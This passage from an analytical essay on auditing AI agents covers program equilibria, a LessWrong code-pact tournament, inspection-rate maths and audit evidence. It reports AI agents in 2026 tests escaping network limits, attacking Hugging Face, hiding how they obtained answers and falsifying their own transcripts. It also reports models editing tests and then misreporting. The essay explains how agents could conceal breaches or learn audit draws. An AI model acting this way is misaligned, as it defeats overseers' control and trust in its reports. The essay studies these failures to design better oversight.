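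Fingerprints also change with trivial updates, such as a corrected spelling mistake, so the auditor needs a policy on which updates require a new certificate.

### Agents that check each other

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) named the idea that agents could police a pact themselves by reading each other's code, two decades before Tennenholtz's work with Madmon on the bargaining pact. Suppose two players each choose between taking $1 and giving the other player $3. Each is $1 better off taking, whatever the other does, so both take and end up with $1 each. If both had given, they would have had $3 each.

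Now suppose each player submits a program that receives the text of the other program before it chooses. Both players submit the same program, which gives if the other program's text is identical to its own and takes otherwise. Both programs give, and each player gets $3. A player who submits anything else gets at most $1, because the other program will take. Neither player can gain by switching, which makes this a program equilibrium. McAfee and Howard published the same method in the 1980s, according to *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022). Tennenholtz proved that the method can sustain any outcome in which each player gets at least as much as they would if the others did their best to punish them.

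This pact would be ideal, since cheating would be punished automatically and nobody would have to trust a report. But it depends on Tennenholtz's assumption that the programs run on a shared computer, which gives each one the other's true text. Someone has to operate that computer honestly. If each firm runs its own agent instead, the firms again need something like attestation.

Comparing text is also very fragile. In *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Oesterheld, who researches these games, told Filan that the scheme would break if one program had an extra space or stated the same rule in a different order, as in "if the programs differ, take; otherwise, give". *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that an agent written in C++ and one written in Python would always betray each other.

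Later designs look at what the other program does. One searches for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate, and cooperates only if it finds one. Two such programs cooperate with each other, even though each seems to need the other to cooperate first. But nobody has a practical way to prove this about a large language model.

Another design simulates its opponent and responds to the result. Two programs that simulate each other could go on forever, so *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes a program that occasionally cooperates without running a simulation. If it does so 5% of the time, the chain involves 20 programs on average. This method can work with programs that are hard to interpret, but with three players at the same rate, each simulated program starts an average of 1.9 more, and the number can grow without limit.

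Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, proved that the approach fails if each player can change what its program does without changing what the other observes. The only stable outcomes are then those of the ordinary game, leaving aside random choices of program. In the example, a player could submit a program that looks cooperative but takes the $1. The other program would still give $3, so the cheating player would end up with $4 and cooperation would collapse.

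An agent can pass all of an auditor's tests and behave differently elsewhere, so testing deters cheating only if the agent cannot tell a test from a real deal.

Partial information about an opponent can be enough for cooperation. Duclaux and colleagues simulated a population of eight simple programs that cooperated only when at least 80% sure that they were facing a suitable opponent. When the programs' information removed 47% of the uncertainty about who the opponent was, every stable outcome was mutual betrayal. At 48%, full cooperation became possible and every simulated population reached it. I don't expect the exact figure to apply to real agents, and even the existence of a single sharp threshold depends on an assumption about an unsolved problem in logic.

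Between competing firms, the cooperation in these models may be collusion. Two pricing agents that can read each other's code could use that access to keep prices high, which is a good reason to show the code to an auditor rather than a rival.

### The Darwin Game

In 2020 lsusr, a user of the online forum LessWrong, ran a tournament in which a group of contestants tried to enforce a pact by comparing code. *The Darwin Game* (2020) contains the rules and the contestants' accounts.

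Each entry was a program, or bot. On every turn of a match, both bots named a whole number from 0 to 5. If the numbers added up to 5 or less, each bot scored its own number; otherwise, neither scored. Two bots that took turns playing 2 and 3 would each score 250 in a 100-turn match. A bot that always played 3 would score 300 against one that always played 2, but nothing against another that always played 3.

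Every contestant started with 100 copies of their bot in a shared pool. A bot's share of the points in one round became its share of the pool in the next. Bots could read their opponents' source code, and because lsusr ran all the matches, their opponents had to run the code they had read.

A contestant called Vanilla_cabs proposed the pact. In an earlier game of this kind, a group had cooperated against everyone else, but one member played both sides and preyed on the rest. Vanilla_cabs's solution was CloneBot, which would check that its opponent had the same code and, if so, share the points evenly from the first turn. "No way to cheat that!" Vanilla_cabs wrote. The clones would grow more aggressive towards outsiders as the game went on. Each member would also write a private section of code, which the check ignored, and the clones would use these sections to fight each other from round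 90.

Ten contestants joined, including Vanilla_cabs, who had written the check and hoped to win. Vanilla_cabs kept the membership list secret until just before the deadline, and later explained that this was partly to stop the other members from plotting without them. Vanilla_cabs said they had used this position only defensively, but also that an offer they received had influenced their own private section.

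Vanilla_cabs deliberately left a flaw in the check and showed the code to three early recruits, intending to trust whoever reported it with the search for subtler flaws. Only Lanrian reported it. philh had found the flaw and planned to exploit it, but when Vanilla_cabs asked whether the code was airtight, replied, "I don't see anything I want to flag." Taleuntum had claimed to want to join to look for mistakes, found one, and pretended to be too busy to review the code. Lanrian's report still did not earn Vanilla_cabs's trust, because Vanilla_cabs was suspicious of an unrelated request from Lanrian, which turned out to be sincere.

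After Vanilla_cabs fixed the flaw, philh and Taleuntum looked for another, found nothing and submitted ordinary clones. Multicore asked to join late, and Vanilla_cabs felt unable to refuse because he was worried about falling below the minimum of six members. Multicore commented on other parts of the code but intentionally said nothing about security. After more than eight hours of work, Multicore found a way to disguise a different program so that it passed the text comparison as a clone.

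The disguised bot, EarlyBirdMimicBot, shared points with the clones but kept cooperating with outsiders. Suppose half of a bot's opponents are clones and half are outsiders that will take turns but never give way. A clone that always plays 3 against outsiders scores 250 in half its matches and almost nothing in the rest, for an average of about 125. The mimic averages 250, so its share of the pool grows twice as fast.

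Two runs of the tournament had faulty software. In the final run, described in *The Darwin Game—Conclusion*, EarlyBirdMimicBot took the lead between rounds 21 and 40 and eventually replaced every other bot. The honest clones died out before round 90, so their private sections never ran. philh had given a 75% chance that a clone would win and a 5% chance that one would misbehave.

The disguise may not have decided the result. Multicore's bot also gave way to aggressive opponents early, which earned it points that less flexible bots lost. A simple cooperative bot from outside the pact came second, and a clone won one of the faulty runs. But the pact was supposed to make cheating impossible, and nobody noticed the cheat until Multicore confessed.

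### What an outside auditor would have changed

An auditor with no bot in the game could have held the code and the membership list without using them to win. It would also have had no reason to accept a doubtful late applicant, unless its fee depended on the pact going ahead.

Outside reviewers would also have had less reason to stay silent about flaws. philh and Taleuntum stood to gain more by keeping a flaw secret than by reporting it. A reviewer who was not competing could not have used it, and the members could have offered a reward for each flaw reported. Planting a flaw was an easy way to find out who would report it, but a poor test of who could find a difficult one. philh and Taleuntum were highly motivated to find a second flaw and still missed the one Multicore used, so an honest auditor reading the same code might also have missed it.

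Multicore's bot passed Vanilla_cabs's official checking tool, so an independent auditor using that tool would also have certified it. The auditor would have done better to run every member's bot against the same outsiders in the early rounds and compare their moves. Honest clones should have played identically, so a single different move would have exposed the mimic. Testing it only against other clones would not have exposed it, because it cooperated with them.

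Bots could read their opponents' code, so a cheating bot might have recognised an artificial test opponent and behaved well. The auditor could have avoided this by using the real entries as test opponents after the deadline. The auditor would also have had to isolate each bot. According to *The Darwin Game—Rounds 1 to 2*, a contestant called Measure entered a bot that took control of a rival when the rival tried to simulate it.

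Measure had stayed out of the pact and asked its members beforehand how surprised they would be if someone got past the check. Measure also objected to the pact's purpose, which was to drive everyone else out of the game. An auditor could not have fixed this problem by enforcing the pact better. If ten pricing agents made a similar agreement, an auditor who confirmed that they were all keeping it would be helping them collude.

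## Deciding how often to inspect and what to keep secret

Once the auditor knows which agent is running, it still has to find out how the agent behaves in real deals. To check one timber order, the sawmills' auditor has to gather both offers, the buyer's receipt and the auctioneer's records, and recompute the price. Checking all 10,000 orders would probably cost more than the £40,000 the auctioneer could skim from them. The auditor can check a sample instead, but it has to decide how large a sample to take and how much to tell the operator about it.

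### The deterrence condition

Suppose an operator cares only about money, and a breach earns it g. The auditor inspects with probability p, an inspection detects the breach with probability d, and detection costs the operator a penalty F. By cheating, the operator expects to lose p × d × F, so compliance pays when

p × d × F ≥ g.

If a breach brings a gain of £10,000, the penalty is £200,000 and inspections detect 80% of breaches, the probability of inspecting an action, p, must be at least 10,000 / (0.8 × 200,000), or 6.25%, for the expected penalty to match the gain. The auditor must therefore inspect at least one action in 16.

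Now suppose the operator can spend £1,000 on hiding the breach, which cuts d from 0.8 to 0.2. The breach then earns only £9,000, but to deter it p has to be at least 9,000 / (0.2 × 200,000), or 22.5%, which is more than three times the 6.25% needed for an open breach. At any rate between the two, an open breach loses money and a concealed one makes money, so the auditor has to plan for the concealed one.

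F is everything the operator loses when a breach is detected, including any of the gain it must repay. If the auctioneer only has to repay the £4 when caught, F equals g, and the condition holds only if the auditor inspects every order and never misses a breach.

The required inspection rate also rises with the gain from cheating. If the auctioneer can take £4 on an ordinary order and £400 on a large one, then with the same penalty and an 80% detection rate, the auditor must inspect one ordinary order in 40,000 and one large order in 400. An auditor that inspected all orders at one rate would either waste effort on the small ones or inspect the large ones too rarely to deter cheating.

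### Announcing the odds and keeping to them

Inspection games are mathematical models of an inspector with limited resources and someone tempted to break the rules. Researchers have applied them to arms control and to tax and fare evasion. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys the field and gives particular attention to inspectors who announce a strategy and commit to it.

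Suppose an inspection costs the auditor £1,000, an undetected breach costs the parties £50,000, and detection lets them recover the whole loss. The auditor wants to keep the sum of these costs low. For simplicity, suppose also that the operator can't conceal anything.

Without a commitment, neither side can stick to a fixed choice. If the operator always complied, the auditor would save money by never inspecting, and the operator would start to cheat. In the only stable outcome, both act at random. The auditor inspects 6.25% of actions, which makes the operator indifferent between cheating and complying. The operator cheats on 2.5% of actions, which makes the auditor indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting. At that rate, an inspection saves an average of 0.025 × 0.8 × £50,000 = £1,000, which equals its cost. Inspections and undetected breaches together cost an average of £1,250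 per action.

If the auditor instead announces a rate just above 6.25% and keeps to it, the operator complies. Inspections happen about as often as before and cost about £62.50 per action, but the parties lose nothing to breaches, so the total cost is a twentieth of what it was. The operator is no worse off, since cheating earned it nothing on average in the first case. Commitment makes the difference because an uncommitted auditor inspects only if there are enough breaches to make inspecting worthwhile. Von Stengel and Zamir (2004), in *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies*, proved a general version of this result. In a two-player game, a player who can commit to a random strategy does at least as well as in any equilibrium of the game where both players choose at once.

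Once the operator complies, the auditor has a reason to break its commitment, because every inspection costs £1,000 and finds nothing. An auditor on a flat fee could secretly skip a few inspections and keep the money saved, and an operator that expected this would start cheating again.

If the number of inspections is fixed, an operator that keeps count can cheat safely once they are used up. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) gives a formula for timing inspections in this case. Suppose an auditor has one inspection to use in four quarters, and an operator wants to commit one breach. The auditor detects any breach it inspects, and the operator then loses three times what it would have gained. Under the formula, the auditor should inspect with probability 1/7 in the first quarter. If it has not yet inspected, the probability rises to 1/6 in the second quarter, 1/5 in the third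 and 1 in the fourth. The operator's best response is to comply until the auditor has visited and then cheat. It gets that chance 43% of the time, when the visit comes in one of the first three quarters.

The auditor could instead make a separate draw each quarter, with a one in four chance of inspecting. It would still average one inspection a year, but a visit in January would not help the operator predict whether there would be one in April. A breach would then earn the operator nothing on average in any quarter, and with a slightly larger penalty it would lose money on average. The auditor's costs would be less predictable, because it would make no visits in about 32% of years and more than one in about 26%.

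### Fixing the draws in advance

The parties can stop an auditor from skipping inspections without following it around. They need a way to check its audit draws, the random choices of which actions to inspect. The cryptographic commitment that binds an auctioneer to its rule can also bind an auditor to its draws:

1. Before the period begins, the auditor publishes the inspection rate and a code that fixes a long secret number.
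2. After each order, it feeds the secret number and the order's serial number into a public formula, which produces a number from 0 to 9,999. At a rate of 22.5%, it inspects the order if the result is below 2,250.
3. At the end of the period, it reveals the secret number. The mills check it against the published code, rerun the formula and list the orders that the auditor should have inspected.

For 10,000 orders, the list will have about 2,250 entries. If the auditor has reports for only 2,100 of them, both mills can see which 150 are missing. The operator could not have used the list, because only the auditor had it until the period ended. This check catches skipped inspections but not careless ones, since an auditor can file a report on an order it barely looked at.

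The auditor still knows the draws in advance and could sell them to the operator. It could also try many secret numbers until it found one that spared certain orders. Both problems disappear if the formula also uses a public random number, such as a lottery result, drawn after the day's orders have closed. Someone must still prevent the operator from altering its records before that number is drawn.

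The inspection rate and the penalties should be public, because they can deter only operators who know about them. The random draws that select what to inspect should stay secret until the conduct is over. If the auditor has a fixed budget, it should also keep secret how many inspections remain.

### Agents that conceal

Gans and Holden (2026), in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, extend the deterrence condition to agents that can tamper with the evidence. In their model, an agent chooses between an authorised and an unauthorised action, and decides how much to conceal, for example by rewriting its command history or moving a step to a part of the system that keeps fewer logs. The company that provides the agent commits to choosing among evaluators at random, with odds the agent knows. It also sets the penalties and the goals that the agent learns in training.

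Gans and Holden find that rare audits can deter every type of agent if evidence of the breach survives concealment, the agent cannot find out before it acts whether it will be audited, and the provider can raise the penalty beyond loss of the task's reward. The audit rate must be high enough to deter the most tempting combination of breach and concealment. In the example above, that is the concealed breach, which requires a rate of 22.5%.

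More auditing can also lead to fewer detections without preventing a single breach. Suppose 1,000 operators each have one chance to earn the £10,000, with the same penalty and the same £1,000 method of concealment:

| Inspection rate | Most profitable choice | Breaches | Breaches detected, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | Breach openly | 1,000 | 6.4 |
| 2% | Breach and conceal | 1,000 | 4 |
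| 10% | Breach and conceal | 1,000 | 20 |
| 23% | Comply | 0 | 0 |

When the inspection rate rises from 0.8% to 2%, detections fall by more than a third because operators, who are all still cheating, start to hide it. Concealment becomes worthwhile at a rate of about 0.83%. An auditor could easily mistake the fall in detections for progress. Judging auditors by the number of breaches they find would also make the 10% rate look better than the 23% rate, which is the only one that works.

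The condition can't be met if an agent can erase all the evidence for less than the breach earns. Erasing it makes d zero, so the expected penalty is zero however often the auditor inspects and however large F is. The parties then need records the agent can't erase, or a way to make the breach less profitable or concealment more expensive.

An agent that can find out the draw in advance causes a different problem. Suppose it can pay £1,000 to learn whether the auditor will inspect its next action, and it then cheats only when the answer is no. At an inspection rate of 22.5%, this earns it an average of 0.775 × £10,000 − £1,000, or £6,750. The agent never pays the penalty, so it makes no difference whether the fine is £200,000 or £200 million. To make buying the information unprofitable, the auditor would have to inspect 90% of actions or, at the 22.5% rate, raise the agent's cost of discovering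 the draw to at least £7,750. Gans and Holden point out that large penalties and rare audits, the cheapest combination in theory, are also the most vulnerable to this kind of spying.

Gans and Holden use their model to explain an incident in July 2026, when AI agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests escaped their network restrictions and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents were supposed to exploit particular weaknesses and submit the answers they found. Many already had the answers by unauthorised means, but they expected a check on how they had obtained them, so they kept attacking other systems to look for a way to defeat that check. OpenAI's grader made no such check. The prospect of an audit changed the agents' behaviour, but much of the change was an effort to conceal how they had obtained the answers.

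The evidence of the main breach survived the agents' attempts to alter it. In Gans and Holden's analysis, the penalty was too small and the grader was chosen too early. The agents expected at worst to be disqualified, which meant losing only the credit for the task. No OpenAI model had ever solved most of the tasks they discussed, so they would have earned nothing by stopping and had nothing to lose by cheating. Because the grader was fixed in advance, the agents could also benefit from learning about it.

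The same problem could arise with a bargaining agent that scores 100 for closing a deal and 0 for walking away. If no honest deal is available, and the auditor catches 90% of dishonest deals and cancels their score, cheating still earns 10 on average. The operator could fix this by giving the agent more than 10 for reporting that it found no acceptable deal. The auditor should also avoid a penalty that applies only once, such as loss of a certificate. Some of the agents that believed they were already disqualified had no reason to stop, and a further fine for each breach would have given them one.

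*Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026) models the same incident as a large crowd of agents that each respond to what the rest are doing. According to the paper, agents that watched others attack for days without consequences would lower their estimate of the risk, so the possibility of detection would stop deterring them unless they sometimes saw others get caught. An auditor therefore has a reason to publish its past findings, even though it keeps its future draws secret.

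### What a penalty means for software

F has to be something the operator would lose, such as a deposit, a contract payment or its customers, because the operator, unlike a pricing program of a few hundred lines, can weigh a fine against a profit.

With an AI system, the penalty can also be a low score in training. Gans and Holden note that fines for people are limited by what they own and by what they will agree to risk, whereas an AI provider can make the penalty in its agent's training as large as it likes. But the provider in their model wants the agent to comply. In a pact between rivals, Firm 1 trains or configures its own agent and may itself want to cheat. An outside auditor cannot set the agent's training penalties, so it has to rely on what it can take from the firm.

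Fines are therefore limited, as usual, by what the operator can pay. If the operator is a small company with £50,000 to lose, a £200,000 fine deters it no more than a £50,000 fine would. The auditor then has to inspect 25% of actions to deter the open breach and 90% to deter the concealed one. A deposit makes the money easier to collect, but it does not help if the operator cannot afford a large enough one.

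Mistaken findings also limit how large fines can be. If an inspection wrongly reports a breach 5% of the time when there is none, an operator that complies can still be fined, and the required inspection rate in the concealment example rises from 22.5% to 30%. An honest operator would then expect to lose 0.3 × 0.05 × £200,000 = £3,000 on every action subject to audit. Few firms would join such a scheme without compensation or a reliable way to appeal.

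Telling an AI agent that it may face an audit is much weaker than making its operator pay. Gans and Holden warn that a penalty that exists only on paper may not change which action the agent prefers. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) tested whether AI models would cheat on programming tasks, for example by editing the tests their code had to pass. A threat of review deterred only one of the models in the main experiment, but one sentence stating the rule stopped the cheating in all of them. The models that cheated clearly explained the conflict to the user in only 27% of cases, so an auditor should not rely on the agent's own account.

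Oversight had equally uneven effects on pricing. In *Oversight is Not Compliance*, Anto and Vazquez simulated markets with two competing sellers and several kinds of oversight. Giving the overseer a veto brought Claude Sonnet 4's prices to the competitive level. DeepSeek-Chat V3 priced below that level when the overseer could ask it to revise a price once, and GPT-5.4 mini kept its prices too high under every kind of oversight. Putting the conduct rule in the agent's instructions takes almost no effort, so an operator should do it, but the auditor should not assume that a warning that worked on one model will work on another.

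Operators can also respond to a penalty by finding a new way to cheat. *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) models a regulator that uses AI to detect harmful conduct by a firm. After each sanction, the firm can pay to redesign its conduct so that the regulator has to detect it again. For example, if the auditor catches the auctioneer adding 5% to B's offers, the auctioneer might start delaying B's notices instead. The paper finds that when penalties are limited, a moderate increase in monitoring can create more work for the regulator without reducing the harm. Only investment in monitoring above a certain threshold makes the firm stop redesigning.

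### Road audits in Indonesia

The best evidence on announced audits comes from a study of people. *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) reports an experiment in 608 Indonesian villages that were each about to build a road with a government grant. A typical grant was about $8,800, more than a village's usual annual budget. Each village normally had about a 4% chance of an audit by the government's audit agency. Olken randomly chose 283 villages to be told that the agency would definitely audit them, and left the other 325 at the usual rate. The 283 villages heard this after finalizing their budgets but before buying any materials.

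During construction, the agency audited one village in each of the selected subdistricts, mainly to show that the threat was real. After the roads were finished, it audited all 283 villages and read out its findings at public meetings.

Olken measured the theft independently of the agency. His engineers dug ten holes in each road to estimate how much sand, rock and gravel it contained, and his team asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages. They also built four short test roads to see how much material is lost without theft. Olken calculated the missing money as the difference between what a village said it had spent and what the road should have cost.

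In the villages with the usual audit rate, 27.7% of the road money was missing, compared with 19.2% in those that expected an audit. This 8.5-point difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. When smaller works such as culverts were included, the difference was 9.1 points and statistically significant. Overall, Olken estimates that expecting an audit reduced the missing share by about eight points, or 30%. One analysis of the roads alone gave a reduction of 4.8 points.

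Most of the effect seems to have come from the threat of an audit. Villages that were audited during construction did not do significantly better than those that were only waiting for an audit, and Olken's engineers took their measurements before the final audits.

Almost a fifth of the money still went missing when an audit was certain. The deterrence condition can explain this, because raising p to 100% does not help much if d and F are low. The auditors reported problems in 90% of villages, but these were mostly procedural, such as missing receipts, and did not prove theft. Prosecutions were rare. Village heads who faced re-election within two years had more to lose from a bad report, and Olken estimated that only about 6% was missing in their villages.

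The audits also seem to have pushed some of the corruption elsewhere. The auditors did not check who was hired, and in villages that expected an audit, project officials gave more jobs to their relatives. An operator might respond the same way if an auditor checked its prices but not its delays.

Olken tested audits that were certain to happen rather than secret random ones, so his results do not show that a 6.25% or 22.5% inspection rate would be enough. But they suggest that an auditor should be sure its inspections can produce usable evidence before it pays for more of them.

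### What a clean sample shows

An auditor may also want to estimate how often an agent breaks the rule. This takes a different calculation, because deterrence depends on the share of actions inspected, while the precision of an estimate depends mostly on the number inspected.

Suppose an auditor inspects 300 randomly chosen orders and finds no breach. If the agent broke the rule on 1% of orders, the chance of 300 clean inspections would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the breach rate is below about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of clean inspections approximates this bound, so a bound of 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean inspections. If the auditor finds one breach in 300, the bound rises to about 1.6%.

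These figures assume that inspections never miss a breach. If they detect only 80% of breaches, 300 clean inspections give an upper bound of about 1.25% on the breach rate. If concealment has cut detection to 20%, the upper bound is about 5%. Even an actual breach rate of 1% would mean 100 breaches in 10,000 orders, and all of them could be in the largest orders.

A sample size that works for bounding the breach rate may not work for deterrence, or vice versa. For an operator with 10 million orders, 300 inspections give the same 1% bound, but the chance of inspecting any particular order is 0.003%. At that rate, with 80% detection, deterring a £10,000 breach would take a penalty of more than £400 million. For an operator with 80 orders, a 22.5% inspection rate means 18 inspections. That is enough to deter the concealed breach in the earlier example, but 18 clean results cannot rule out as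 many as 10 breaches among the 80 orders.

An estimate from inspections also describes the agent's conduct only under the current audit scheme. If the operator complies because of the penalty, 300 clean inspections are what the auditor should expect, and they are weak evidence of what would happen if the inspections stopped.

The calculation works only if the agent cannot tell when the auditor is inspecting it. An agent that always knew could behave perfectly in all 300 inspected orders and cheat in all the others. *Blindfold* (Zhu, Zuo and Sun, 2026) proves that if an agent can tell, even imperfectly, which actions an auditor will inspect, the estimated breach rate can be too low, and inspecting more often does not make the estimate valid.

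*Imperfect Recall and AI delegation* explores the benefits of hiding from an AI agent whether a task is real or a test. The uncertainty can make an agent with bad aims behave well in real tasks, in case they are tests, and can also lead it to reveal those aims in a test it mistakes for a real task. An auditor that samples real orders only after they close keeps the agent equally uncertain, but it discovers breaches too late to prevent them.

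## Collecting records without exposing rivals' secrets

An inspection can only be as good as its records, and the audited operator usually keeps most of them. Before relying on a record, the auditor needs to know who could have altered it and what it leaves out. The auditor also has to collect records from firms that would never show them to each other.

### Who could have falsified a record

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) sorts audit evidence into four grades by who could falsify it without detection. It grades the auditor's independence separately.

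| Grade | Evidence | Who could still falsify it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent's own account | The agent, and anyone who controls it or its records |
| 1 | Logs kept by the operator or the model's provider | The operator, the provider or whoever hosts the machine |
| 2 | Signed logs with an outside witness | The provider, if it invents a record before the witness is involved |
| 3 | Records made inside attested hardware | Someone who has broken the hardware's protection or its signing system |

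Suppose the sawmills' auditor wants to know whether A received the right price for an order. At grade 0, the auditor asks the auctioneer, which replies that B offered £81. The auctioneer already told A this, so the reply adds nothing. At grade 1, the auditor reads the operator's log. The agent may be unable to change this log, but the operator can, and it has a motive to do so if it wants to hide the £40,000 in payments it skimmed.

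At grade 2, the program signs each record as it makes it. Every hour, say, the operator uses a hash function to reduce the whole log to one short code and sends the code to an outside witness. If the operator later changes B's £85 to £81, the log will no longer match the witness's code. The auditor can check one record without seeing the whole log, because the operator can prove that a log of a million records contained it by supplying about 20 other codes. The auditor also checks that each hour's log includes everything from the hour before, so the operator cannot quietly replace one version with another.

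But the operator could enter a false £81 at 14:10 and send the code at 15:00, and the witness would be protecting a false record. The mills can easily prevent part of this by signing their own offers. The auctioneer could still hide B's £85, but it could not produce an £81 offer with B's signature.

Grade 3 narrows the gap further by ensuring that the operator cannot write records itself. The auditor checks that the hardware attests to the announced program and that the key for signing records exists only inside that program.

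Ghanem and Al-Bander give a body of evidence the grade of its weakest essential record. If the auditor has attested records of both mills' offers but knows what the buyer paid only from the operator's spreadsheet, its finding about the missing £4 is grade 1. Getting the buyer's own receipt would improve the audit more than further protecting the offers.

### Unaltered but incomplete

A record can pass all of these checks and still mislead the auditor because part of it is missing. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a verification provider that measured its own records of 3,413 public web addresses. It had to exclude 82 of them because it might have read only part of the content. For 74 of those, its tool had stopped reading at its limit of exactly 8,388,608 bytes. A signature on such a file proves only that nobody has changed the first eight megabytes. Checking a file's length also does little to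 detect changes, since 294 of the 298 pages whose content changed between readings stayed exactly the same length.

Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want every essential record to come with a statement of whether the recording finished, which population it came from, and what the record-keeper excluded and why. Without that statement, an auditor may draw conclusions only about the part it has seen, even if the record is grade 3.

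For the sawmills, the statement might read "all 10,000 completed orders from January to June, leaving out a further 140 that buyers cancelled". The operator could lie about this too, so the auditor should compare it with a count that the operator does not control. If the mills' own files list 10,200 order notices for those months, the statement does not account for 60 of them, and the auctioneer has to explain why.

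### What outsiders could reconstruct at OpenAI

Agents from OpenAI's cybersecurity tests broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and investigators found both falsified and missing records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports the investigation by two staff from METR, which evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They could request data but not search OpenAI's systems themselves, and they could not question the main model involved because OpenAI had deactivated it.

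OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. Transcripts chosen this way are a poor guide to what the other agents were doing. After METR noted that its data was incomplete, OpenAI used a simple search for agents that had visited an unsanctioned message board and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which were also in the first set. The investigators also had more than 70,000 messages and files from the board.

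To test how complete the transcripts were, METR drew 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. It concluded that it had transcripts for the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, but many transcripts had gaps, so they contained a little over 90% of the activity itself. An auditor of bargaining agents could run a similar test by checking whether messages that one firm received appear in the other firm's log.

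With both kinds of record, the investigators could follow a request from one agent to the next and read the second agent's reasons for going along with it. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack, mainly to learn how their test's scoring worked. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that traced back to a single coordinating agent, which an examiner who read only one agent's transcript could easily have missed.

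But some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. METR found clear evidence of this in at least 96 of them, or about 7%. All the cases it found were small, obvious experiments, but it could not rule out subtler ones. These transcripts therefore did not meet even grade 1, which assumes that the agent cannot tamper with the operator's log.

The message board's history was also uncertain, because agents had gained administrator access to the system that held it by 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied the board. METR thought it unlikely that the agents had changed the messages in any important way but couldn't rule it out. If an outside witness had received a code computed from the board's messages every hour, any later change to the older messages would have been obvious.

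The transcripts gave times only for the start and end of each agent's run, so METR had to estimate when everything else happened. Many transcripts were millions of tokens (word fragments) long. The three investigators could not read them all, so they left most of the analysis to AI agents, which made some errors that the investigators did not notice for some time. The agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training and whether OpenAI's safeguards worked.

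### When two logs disagree

In a commercial dispute, the auditor usually has far fewer records, but it also has two firms with money riding on them. Suppose sawmill A's agent sells 500 loads of timber to a housebuilder's agent. A invoices the builder for £84 a load, and the builder insists that they agreed on £81. The difference comes to £1,500. Each firm gives the auditor its log:

| Time | A's log | Builder's log |
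|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | A offers £86 | A offers £86 |
| 14:01 | Builder offers £79 | Builder offers £79 |
| 14:02 | A offers £81 | A offers £81 |
| 14:03 | A withdraws £81 and offers £84 | No entry |
| 14:04 | Builder accepts | Builder accepts |

Either the builder deleted the 14:03 message, or A invented it afterwards, or it never arrived.

The auditor can treat the matching entries as settled because the firms have opposite interests in this dispute. It should be more careful if the two firms might be colluding against someone else.

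Next, it should look at the acceptance. If each message includes a code computed from the message it answers, the builder's signed acceptance identifies the offer its agent accepted. A code for the £84 offer means the builder received the 14:03 message and its log is missing an entry. A code for the £81 offer means the builder's agent agreed to £81, though A may already have withdrawn that offer.

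If the acceptance contains only the word "accepted", the auditor needs other evidence. A's signature on the 14:03 message is weak evidence, because A could have written and signed the message the next day. If a witness received a code covering that message before 14:04, A did not invent it after the sale, but the message might still not have been delivered. To prove delivery, A needs something it could not have made itself, such as a receipt signed by the builder's agent or a log from the messaging service.

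If no such evidence exists, both logs may be honest, so the auditor should report that it cannot establish delivery and not guess which firm is lying. The price depends on whether the firms announced a rule for lost messages. If they agreed that a withdrawal counts only once the other agent has acknowledged it, the builder pays £81, even though A did nothing dishonest.

### Evidence that helps a rival

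Suppose instead that the message did arrive, and the builder complains that A had no right to withdraw its offer. A's announced rule allows its agent to withdraw an offer only if another buyer has bid more for the same timber. A can clear itself by producing its full log, which contains a bid of £84 from a competing builder. The log also contains the agent's instructions, including the lowest price it may accept, £78.

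The first builder would learn its competitor's bid and how far it could push A next time. If it used this to buy another 500 loads at £78 instead of £81, A would lose £1,500, as much as the whole amount in dispute. A might reasonably prefer to accept the lower price now and keep its log private.

If A redacted its own log, it would be choosing the evidence. The auditor needs to see everything that might bear on the complaint, but the builder needs only the result. Because A's rule is public, even a report that says only that A complied with it would let the builder work out that somebody else bid more than £81. The firms should therefore agree on the wording of possible findings, and check what each would reveal, before the auditor opens the logs.

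### Three ways to examine private records

| Method | Who sees the raw records | What it can decide | What the firms must rely on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential human review | The reviewers | Almost any question, including ones that come up during the review | The reviewers' discretion |
| Protected hardware that runs agreed queries | Nobody except the firm that supplied them, if the system works | Questions that both firms approved in advance | The hardware and the approved code |
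| Cryptographic proof | The firm that owns them | Questions with an exact mathematical form | The mathematics, the software and the records the firm committed to |

For a £1,500 dispute, a human reviewer is probably the only affordable choice. The reviewer can read both logs, notice that the acceptance refers to the wrong message and ask for a receipt that nobody thought to include. But the reviewer also learns both firms' limits and could reveal them, accidentally or deliberately.

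The report itself can also leak secrets. METR let OpenAI remove any non-public information from METR's report except the scope and terms of the work. In return, the report opens by stating whether OpenAI removed anything important to the conclusions without a note in the text, so readers know if a redaction has distorted the findings. An auditor dealing with two rivals would also need to check the draft with each firm separately, because if A saw the whole draft first, it could read the builder's secrets before the builder could remove them.

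A could use a zero-knowledge proof, which can also keep a seller's reserve secret, to show that it held a bid above £81 without revealing the amount or the bidder. A would need to have committed to its bids before the dispute, and the competing builder would need to have signed its bid. Otherwise, A could invent one. A proof is less useful if a builder complains that A's agent misled it about how much timber was left, because someone would first have to define "misled" mathematically. Other cryptographic methods can compute an answer from several firms' secret data, but they are often too slow and also require an exact question.

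### Google's double-blind evaluation

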